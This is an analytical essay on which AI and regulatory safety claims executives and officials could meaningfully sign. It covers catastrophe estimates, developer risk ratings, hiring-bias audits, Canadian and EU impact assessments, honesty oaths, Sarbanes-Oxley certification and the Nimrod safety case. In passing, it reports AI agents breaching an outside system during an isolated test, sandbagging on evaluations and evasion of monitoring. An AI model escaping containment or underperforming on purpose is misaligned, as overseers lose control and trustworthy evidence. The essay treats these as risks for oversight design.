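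The US government set a precedent in terrorism insurance when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and wind direction. With that much detail, an underwriter has to ask which buildings would close and who would claim. Writing down every step can also lower an estimate, because a vague fear may then look less likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps such steps for six kinds of catastrophe, including loss of control, but does not assign probabilities.

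A signer could certify that the analysts examined a published list of scenarios and recorded an estimate for each, but no one could certify that the list is complete.

### Counting near misses

An analyst can also study smaller failures that might have led to a catastrophe, and multiply how often they happen by the chance that each one escalates. If containment fails five times a year and one failure in 1,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 1 in 200.

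In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during an internal test that should have kept them away from outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk that August and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Before these events, a developer might have certified that its test environments were isolated and regarded this as a plain fact about its equipment. Anyone who signs such a statement now should have to show who has tried to break out of those environments, and how recently.

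The incidents provide much less evidence about escalation. If none of five containment failures led to catastrophe, the zero-event bound rules out only an escalation chance above 45 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that loss of control has no relevant historical data.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) measures 13 aspects of a model's behaviour under three headings: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and evasion of monitoring. Its premise is that earlier work measured warning signs one at a time and left unclear how to combine them. A combined score could show that one model is more worrying than another, but converting it into a probability would require data on whether AI systems with known scores permanently escaped control, which nobody has.

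### What developers now assert

Developers mostly report whether a model has reached a threshold or rate the risk in words, rather than giving a probability. These two kinds of statement commit them to very different things.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe abilities. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model gives enough help with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Someone who signs a finding under OpenAI's definition vouches for what a model did in tests, while someone who signs under Google DeepMind's also vouches for a forecast of what criminals will do and how much harm they will cause. Anterola and colleagues record that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026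 without having set a firm threshold for it.

It is much easier to certify that a model has reached an ability threshold than that it hasn't. One reproducible demonstration proves that it has, whereas proving that it hasn't would require showing that no prompt, tool or extra training could bring the ability out. A developer that can prove neither can state that it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold. The signer then attests only to what the developer doesn't know, and years of harmless use would not make the statement false. Signing it can still be valuable if the developer's framework then requires the same safeguards as for a confirmed finding, but if nothing follows from the statement, it protects only the company.

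Risk ratings are harder to state precisely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was very low but "not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic again wrote "Very low but not negligible", and in August it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The change shows that the company's estimate rose, but not whether it rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 or from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. No later event short of a catastrophe would show that the rating was wrong.

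The reasoning behind the rating is easier to examine than the rating itself. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks the August rating into separate claims, including that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is not catastrophic and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It adds that deliberate underperformance in tests is inherently hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one recent cyber incident when it published. An executive could sign some of these claims and decline to sign others, which isn't possible with a one-word rating.

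Outside review has also shown that a risk rating can lack adequate support. METR (2026), which had access to unpublished material, examined Anthropic's February claim of "very low" catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated this risk "low" in August, but with less conviction because models had become too capable for its best tests. A capability test that every new model passes can no longer show that a model is safe because it lacks the capability.

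In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them. Where state law requires a company to follow its own framework, undefined words make it hard to show that the company violated the framework.

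### Numbers or words?

Kay and King's complaint about false precision applies to much of this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly warns that a simplified score can end discussion too early. A minister may read the estimate of 1.0 percent and never see the range of 0.15 to 13 percent. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as an estimate.

Murray and colleagues argue the opposite, that experts who publish numbers can find out where they disagree. Two people can both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. If each fills in a model, they may discover that they agree about the number of attackers and differ only about the damage, which they can investigate. Righetti's reviewers gave the public this kind of information, which was missing from the August rating.

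Friedman's argument that people who refuse to name a probability must still decide also applies to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares concerns about AI with those of the space shuttle Challenger's engineers, which weren't backed by large statistical trials either. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states have a legal duty to act against AI's threat to human survival even though scientists don't agree on its probability. If they are right, a government can't excuse inaction on the grounds that nobody will certify a probability.

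On balance, the case for publishing numbers is stronger, provided that the ranges and reasons are published with them. The numbers belong in the factual basis, where readers can dispute them. The signature should cover claims that would still be true if the best estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Claims that a person could sign

Several useful claims can be stated well enough to sign, and a recent method would add one about the chance of new types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a developer who runs a system on independent inputs, sorts each failure by type, and keeps testing until the chance of meeting a new type is below a chosen limit. This doesn't show that the known failures are harmless, and the limit holds only for inputs like those in the test.

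| Claim | Could someone sign it? |
|---|---|
| The model did this in 11 of 20 recorded trials | Yes, from the records |
| On inputs drawn in a stated way, this failure occurs less than once in 100 | Yes, after about 300 independent clean trials |
| The next such input has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new type of failure | Yes, if the testing met the method's conditions |
| This filter ran on all traffic between two dates | Yes, if someone checked the logs for every kind of user |
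| The model has reached a defined ability threshold | Yes, after a reproducible demonstration |
| The model has not reached it | Only as "these tests did not find the ability" |
| These named experts gave a median of 0.3 percent, with this range | Yes, as a report of their opinions |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 | No |
| The risk is "low" | Not until the law or the company defines "low" |

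Each claim about a model also needs a version number and an expiry date. A certified failure rate for one model does not apply to its successor, and even for the same model, a new tool or a new way of prompting can bring out an ability that the original tests missed. The signer could promise to withdraw the claim after a specified event, such as a containment failure or a successful attack on the safeguards, so that the public doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled report to learn that the claim no longer holds.

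## How can harms spread thinly over many people be counted?

Small overcharges, petty scams and unfair rejections happen every day, so an analyst has plenty of cases to count, whereas catastrophes are hard to certify because there are no past cases. A safety-impact statement can still miss these everyday harms because each case is tiny, several products contribute to the harm, and no single rule or model does enough harm to require an assessment.

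### How a large loss stays below every threshold

Suppose a law requires a full assessment of any rule that could cost the public more than $250 million a year. A rule that costs 100 million people $2 each per year totals $200 million, so it is exempt. Ten such rules would cost the public $2 billion a year, and none would need a full assessment. If each rule were just under the threshold, the total would approach $2.5 billion. Small-entity certifications often leave their thresholds undefined, but these losses would go unassessed even with a clear threshold and truthful certifications.

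Harm from products can go uncounted in a similar way. Suppose a scammer could use any of five AI models equally well. Withdrawing one would prevent no scams, because the scammer would switch to another. Each developer could therefore truthfully certify that its model adds nothing to the public's losses, even if withdrawing all five would save people $1 billion a year. A rule statement could count that $1 billion if the rule covered all five models.

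The same test can also overstate the harm. If a scam needs a model to write the message, a phone company to deliver it and a bank to pay out, stopping any one of them would prevent the whole loss. Adding up the losses each company could have prevented would therefore give three times what the victims lost. An official should count the victims' total loss once, then estimate how much of it a rule could prevent.

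### What New York City's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers one diffuse harm, discrimination by hiring software. An employer that relies on such software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software.

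The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but New York City's law sets no minimum. The city's guidance says employers don't have to act on the results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

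Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found only nine such ratios out of 386. These results are compatible because the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios occurred at random at that study's rate, about half of all reports that long would contain one. The same results could therefore let a vendor advertise that 98 percent of its ratios were 0.8 or higher and a critic complain that half the audits showed a problem.

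Missing data make both figures uncertain. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and the best group's rate is 45 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.89. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belong to the first group, its true rate could be anywhere from 40 in 150 to 90 in 150, and the ratio anywhere from 0.59 to 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That share fell to 28 percent if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

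Even a complete audit wouldn't show how much discrimination the software causes, because it has no human baseline. *Null Compliance* points out that no law requires employers to publish the same ratios for human recruiters. If recruiters would have advanced 30 percent of white applicants and 18 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.6, then a tool with a ratio of 0.7 narrows the gap. The ratio also doesn't measure how much a rejection harms the applicant. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that such metrics in general measure harm only indirectly and can miss economic losses.

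An executive could defend a statement such as "last year this tool advanced 30 percent of white applicants and 21 percent of Black applicants, and we do not know the race of 12 percent". Some companies have claimed much more. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group.

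Attribution is harder still for employment. Suppose employment of people in their early twenties falls by 6 percent in occupations that use AI heavily and by 2 percent elsewhere. An official could certify the four-point gap, but attributing it to AI means assuming that the two groups of occupations would otherwise have moved together. A rise in interest rates that hit software firms hardest could produce the same gap. Researchers can establish that chatbots persuade people by randomly assigning some to talk to one, but such an experiment doesn't show how many people use persuasive chatbots in ordinary life.

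### Did employers comply, and did anything change?

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, and the employer judges whether it does. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

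Some employers had a reason to hide their results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits therefore probably look better than the unpublished ones. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone. This gives employers another reason to keep a bad result private, even as federal agencies retreat from such cases.

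New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller of enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the responsible department.

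The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* reported that the department was hiring more staff and warning companies about harmful algorithms. The record settlement it describes, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was over delivery workers' pay.

One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. Searches in late 2026 found no other case of an organisation dropping a system because of the bias-audit law or the Canadian and European assessments described below. Even this case doesn't show that applicants were treated more fairly, since nobody published how the tool or its replacement performed.

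Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer there can't satisfy the law by publishing a bad ratio and continuing to use the AI. But it might prefer not to calculate the ratio, so a ban on harmful outcomes works better alongside a duty to measure them.

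### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the attainable points for reducing risk can deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

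Unlike New York City's impact ratio, the level has legal consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. This gives a department a reason to keep its systems below Level III. A system with 88 risk points scores 52 percent, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 44 percent, which moves it to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

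The instructions also reward a department for not knowing the answer to a question, because it must then choose the option with the lowest score. For a question about risk, this treats an unknown danger as a small one. Requiring the highest score instead would give the department a reason to find out.

When Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* covered the scheme in its early days, only one assessment had appeared, and the Treasury Board itself had submitted it. By August 2024 departments had published 22 (World Privacy Forum, 2024). That is few for a directive that took effect in April 2019, but a completion rate can't be calculated from it, because departments had until June 2026 to bring existing systems into line (*SCITUS*, 2026). World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments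 cover systems at the immigration department. Several of these systems could process the same applicant, but each system is scored separately.

The government has fixed some gaps in the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive was unclear about when to publish an assessment and did not require departments to release anything about outside experts' reviews. In April 2023, the government amended the directive to require departments to publish the assessment and information about the reviews before launching a system.

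It is still hard to tell whether the assessments improve the systems. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) consider the most important question about them to be how organisations respond to the evidence. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of assessment, found that officials often do the minimum. Canada could answer the question for its own systems fairly easily. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, but they have to publish only the second version. Publishing both would show what they changed in between.

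### Europe's rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The rule covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They send the results to a regulator.

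This comes closer than the Canadian score to describing who would be harmed, but the organisation doesn't have to estimate how many people would be harmed or how much they would lose. There is no compliance record yet, because the delay to the high-risk duties means the first assessments are not due until December 2027.

Dutch authorities have piloted a similar assessment. Afterwards, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that organisations coordinate their assessments, for example when several municipalities use the same algorithm. This matters for diffuse harms because each municipality sees only its own residents. If an algorithm wrongly rejects 20 people a year in each of 50 municipalities, each municipality could call the problem minor, although it affects 1,000 people a year in total.

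### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | A claim an official could sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative assessment | These ten rules together cost the public about $2 billion a year | Someone must keep a complete list |
| Sampling | Between 1.4 and 2.6 percent of decisions were wrong | Doesn't show the cause without a comparison group |
| Indicator with a trigger | The error rate has stayed below 3 percent since 2026 | Reacts only after people have been harmed |
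| Stating who bears the harm | Most of the loss falls on these groups | Small groups yield little data |

The law could deal with the ten rules through cumulative assessment, which would apply the $250 million threshold to a running total. The second $200 million rule would then trigger a full assessment, and an agency would gain nothing by splitting one rule into several. But a trivial rule could trigger the assessment merely because it came last, so the agency should then assess the whole set. It also needs a complete list of what is in the set. City & State (2026), covering a state audit, wrote that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, so a total based on those reports would omit any tools the agencies left out.

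Sampling is cheap and gives the most defensible estimates. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system describes random manual checks of claims for which the software predicts no change in benefits. Suppose officers check a random 2,000 of a million claims and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 1.4 to 2.6 percent, which implies that between 14,000 and 26,000 people received a wrong decision. If the average loss is $150, the total loss is between $2.1 million and $3.9 million.

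To attribute errors to the software, officers also need a sample of claims handled without it. If they find 30 errors in 2,000 of those, the software appears to add half a percentage point, but the 95 percent range is from a 0.3-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. They would need about 11,000 claims of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference. An official can therefore certify the error rate with the software long before anyone can certify how much the software adds to it. By contrast, when estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, experts agreed more on the increase than on the level.

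An agency can attach a trigger to an indicator, so that it must act when repeated samples cross a set level. For example, it could promise to reassess a system if its error rate exceeds 3 percent in any quarter. It has to compare each rate with a fixed baseline, because a rate that rises slightly every year will never look alarming beside the previous year's. Outsiders also need the old figures, but Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. False alarms are unavoidable. If chance alone sets off each trigger once in 40 checks, an agency that checks ten indicators every quarter should expect one false alarm a year.

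A total also doesn't show how a loss is distributed. A loss of $200 million could mean $2 each for 100 million people or $10,000 each for 20,000, which is much worse for each person affected. A statement should therefore give the total, the number of people affected, and the loss for those hit hardest. New York City's rules make this difficult for the smallest groups, because an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The published audits in *Null Compliance* omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Auditors could combine several years of an employer's data until a group is large enough to report, and until then the employer should state that the audit does not cover that group.

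## Does a personal signature make statements more accurate?

A law can require a finding without requiring anyone to sign it, whether the finding is about a rare disaster or a small daily loss. California, New York and Illinois do this with developers' reports. A signature is worth adding only if it makes the statement more accurate. It might do so by prompting the signer to be honest, exposing them to punishment, or giving them a reason to demand checks from subordinates. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether signing prompts honesty, while most of the evidence on punishment and internal checks comes from company accounts.

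### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people lie less on a form if they sign a promise of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles and were paid $1 for each one they said they had solved. They threw away their worksheets and thought nobody could check, but an identifier on each sheet let the researchers compare real and reported scores. The share who overstated their score was 79 percent among those who signed at the bottom and 37 percent among those who signed at the top. In a second study, of 13,488 car-insurance customers, those who signed at the top reported driving about 10 percent more than those who signed at the bottom.

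Governments around the world tried the idea on their own forms. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original authors, then ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no effect from signing first (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). One of the studies directly repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. In 2012, signing first had lowered reported scores by about one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). In the repeat, the difference was 0.04 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

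In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, presented very strong evidence that someone had fabricated the original paper's insurance data. The data showed as many customers driving 500 miles as 20,000 or 40,000, and none driving more than 50,000, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021). In 2023 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson showed in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* that someone had apparently tampered with the puzzle data too, by moving participants from one group to another by hand.

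The dispute was about where on the form to sign, so it doesn't settle whether signing is better than not signing. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments that compared a signature at the bottom with no signature, and neither found a difference. But one of them is the 2012 puzzle experiment, so only one comparison is usable.

### Oaths, and people who refuse them

The wording of a promise seems to matter more than its position. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play an online game in which they could evade a tax. Some first took one of 21 oaths, and others took none. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect. Experts failed to predict which would work best, so a legislature that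 wants an oath to improve honesty should test the wording first.

An earlier series of seven experiments suggests that loyalty to other people weakens the effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) found that an oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth, so if half of a group would otherwise have cheated, about 44 percent still would after the oath. The oath had no clear effect when participants were also committed to another person. An executive whose colleagues are waiting for a release, or an official whose minister wants a rule, is in much the same position. However, the participants were playing online for small sums, and field studies have found mixed or no support for oaths.

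A refusal to sign can also suggest that a statement is false. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, 685 online workers reported how many heads they had flipped in ten tosses, and the researchers then asked them to swear that the report was true. Sixty-nine refused, and 62 percent of those had claimed ten heads, which a fair coin produces about once in 1,000 sets of ten tosses.

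But 13 percent of those who swore, about 79 people, had also claimed ten heads, compared with 43 who claimed ten heads and refused to swear. Nearly all of these 122 people must have been lying, and almost two-thirds of them were willing to swear to it. An executive who can't release a model without signing has far more to lose by refusing than these workers did, and would presumably refuse less often.

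### What chief executives certify about their accounts

After a run of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify each quarterly and annual report. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), each of them certifies that:

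- they have reviewed the report;
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission;
- based on their knowledge, the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they have designed procedures to bring important information to their attention, and have recently evaluated whether these work;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in financial controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls.

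The signers may not change a word, even if the change looks trivial.

The phrase "based on their knowledge" protects an honest executive whose subordinates have deceived them. On its own, it would also reward executives for not asking about problems. The statement about procedures partly prevents this, because an executive who set up no channel for bad news has certified something false, even without knowing what the bad news was.

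Certifying fair presentation also requires more than compliance, because, as the SEC explains, accounts can follow generally accepted accounting principles and still fail to give investors an accurate picture. A similar clause for AI would require an executive to certify that the published report, taken as a whole, fairly presents what the company knows about its model's dangers. The developer could not then rely on a narrow reading of its own safety framework. An executive could sign this statement honestly much more easily than one claiming that the model is safe.

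A second certificate carries criminal penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful. Either way, the prosecutor has to prove that the signer knew the report didn't meet the requirements. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, of false certification and other charges, although former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him.

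The new certificates added less liability than these sentences suggest. The SEC pointed out that executives who signed company reports could already be liable for misstatements in them. The certificates mainly made it harder for an executive to claim not to have read the report or not to have been responsible for it.

### Did the certificates tell investors anything?

In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their accounts by 14 August. If the signatures gave investors new information, share prices should have risen when executives signed and fallen when they missed the deadline. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found neither effect in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University news release (2007), was that "the market had already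 sorted out which were good or bad".

Other researchers who studied the same order disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that shares of certifying companies rose, on average, by more than market movements would explain. *Taking the Oath*, a study sent to the SEC by its authors, concluded that certification changed how investors responded to financial reports. I would not put much weight on any one of these studies, because their results are sensitive to the choice of dates and companies, and American share prices were volatile in the summer of 2002.

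They also measure investors' reactions. A share price can stay flat either because investors already trust the accounts or because they expect liars to sign as readily as everyone else.

A study of earnings management, the practice of making accounting choices that change reported profits, comes closer to measuring accuracy. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that voluntarily included a certificate were less likely to inflate their profits. It suggests that compulsory certification may make companies that did not volunteer more credible. But honest companies have the least to fear from volunteering, so the signature may have identified them without changing how they behaved. Signing no longer distinguishes these companies once everyone has to do it.

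More accurate accounts after 2002 wouldn't prove that signatures work either, because the Act changed other things as well. For example, the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* required managers to assess their companies' financial controls and publish the results. A company that found and repaired a weak control might have produced more accurate accounts even if nobody had signed them.

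### Auditors who sign in their own names

Britain began requiring the partner who leads an audit to sign the report personally, which lets researchers study the effect of a name without changing who does the work. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had already signed for at least two years. After the change, more analysts followed the British companies. Liu (2017) found that analysts' forecasts of British companies' results became more accurate and closer to one another, both from 2008 to 2010 and from 2004 to 2014.

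The shorter period began during the financial crisis, when forecasting was unusually hard, so forecasts would have improved somewhat anyway. Liu's comparison with other companies reduces this problem but can't eliminate it if the crisis affected British firms differently. Forecast accuracy is also an indirect measure of honest accounts, because a company that artificially smooths its profits from year to year becomes easier to forecast.

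Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit on a separate form filed with the audit regulator, but the partner doesn't personally sign the audit report. American auditors also face a greater threat of lawsuits than British ones, so publishing the partner's name may have less effect. The United States therefore might not have seen the same results as Britain even if it had copied the British rule exactly.

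A published name should matter most when outsiders can build a record of the person's work. An audit partner who signs ten reports a year for a decade leaves investors 100 to compare with later events. The lead partners of the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would sign opinions on a handful of developers, and the events those opinions concern might never happen. Even with the names public, outsiders would need a very long time to learn whose judgement to trust.

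### Making other people check

The SEC estimated that certifying a foreign company's annual report would take about five hours of reading and critical thought. No one can check a large company's accounts in that time, so the signers have to rely on other people. The SEC recommended that each company form a committee to decide what it must disclose, but let companies design their own procedures.

Many companies use sub-certification, in which managers sign for their own parts of the business before the chief executive signs for the whole. The managers are more likely than the chief executive to know whether what they sign is true. Sub-certification could have helped at Anthropic, where biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. If managers had been responsible for certifying each route by which people reached the models, one of them would have had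 to vouch for the contractors' route. That manager might still have signed, assuming the filters were on. Asking for an extract from the logs along with the signature would have made the mistake much harder to miss.

The method can also create false confidence. Suppose an executive's statement rests on 20 sub-certificates, each with a 98 percent chance of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 67 percent. A full set of signatures also doesn't cover a danger that no department checks for. The security team may certify that outsiders can't steal a model, and the testing team may certify that the model performed as expected, when neither has checked whether the model could break out of the test environment.

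New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies requires evidence to support a signed certification. Each year the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must sign either a certification that the company materially complied with the regulation during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for correcting the failures. A certification must be based on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, and the company must keep those records for five years.

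The acknowledgement lets an executive report noncompliance honestly. Without it, the executive would have to sign a false certificate or file none, and colleagues would press hard for the certificate. The Department of Financial Services enforces this cybersecurity regulation, so its RAISE Act office could use it as a model if it can require signatures from AI developers. However, the cybersecurity certificate covers only compliance.

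### Statements that events may never test

A certified bank balance is easy to compare with the bank's records, and accounting fraud often comes to light when a company runs out of cash. Some statements about AI are almost as easy to check. An auditor can find out within weeks whether a test took place, what the result was and who saw it. An executive who lies about these things runs a real risk of being caught, so a signature should deter lies roughly as well as it does for financial accounts.

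The threat of prosecution would deter false statements much less when the claim is about a rare disaster. Suppose an executive certifies that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 but correctly believes it is 1 in 1,000. Over five years in the job, the chance that a catastrophe calls the certificate into question is about 0.5 percent. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive had believed. Doubling the maximum sentence does little when the chance of facing trial is so small. A legislature would do better to attach the penalty to the evidence behind the claim, for example to failing to disclose a test result, because an auditor or an employee can expose that without waiting for a disaster.

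Lawyers can also protect the signer by weakening the statement to be signed. An impact assessment on audit reform (UK government, 2021) provided for a signature confirming that, on the available evidence, it was "a reasonable view of the likely costs, benefits and impact of the leading options". This wording is sensible for a forecast, but almost any later outcome would be consistent with it.

Fixed wording, as in the SEC's certificates, prevents this kind of dilution, but it works only if an informed person can honestly sign the statement. A law that required executives to certify without qualification that a model could not cause a catastrophe would recreate the problem with SB 1047's perjury clause. The most careful executives would refuse, and a company could then assign the certification to someone overconfident enough to sign.

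Liability can also make a signer too cautious, because the signer can be punished for a false assurance, while the harm from delay falls on other people. Suppose another month of testing would deprive users of $160 million in benefits and lower the chance that a certificate is wrong from 2 percent to 1.9 percent. An executive who could go to prison might well insist on the extra month. Frontier developers also face strong competitive pressure to release early, and I suspect this usually outweighs the fear of liability. But the balance could differ for an outside verifier, who gains nothing from an early release and could lose a licence over a bad one.

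### Officials who sign

Neither the Regulatory Flexibility Act nor Britain's Human Rights Act punishes an official who signs a wrong statement. If these laws are a guide, an official who signs a statement about a rule has less to fear. The official may also have left government long before anyone can judge the forecast.

Copying the criminal penalties of Sarbanes-Oxley would be a poor remedy. A rule's safety-impact statement is mostly a forecast, and few people would take a job in which an honest forecast could lead to a criminal investigation. The threat would also give officials another reason not to propose rules. A narrower offence of concealing or altering evidence would avoid most of these problems, because officials can control whether they commit it.

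A better reason to ask officials for signatures is to create internal checks. In the specimen statement for a testing rule, the scientist who ran the trials could sign the claim that tests found a hidden capability in 11 of 20 models. An economist could sign the cost estimate, and another analyst could sign the forecast of what developers would do without the rule. The Administrator would then certify the overall conclusion and attach any part that a staff member declined to sign, with that person's reasons. This works only if staff can refuse without damaging their careers. Otherwise, they will sign even the parts they disagree with.

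## What keeps a safety statement from becoming a formality?

Even staff who are free to refuse a signature have to read what they are signing. Several people approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, without reading it. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Nimrod's was finished in March 2005. On 2 September 2006, one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

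### The Nimrod safety case

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969 and the permanent refuelling system in about 1989, so the danger had existed for years.

The safety case was the best chance to find it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

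BAE listed the fire hazard from the pipe as number H73. BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose the scale of this unfinished work when it handed over its reports. The Ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

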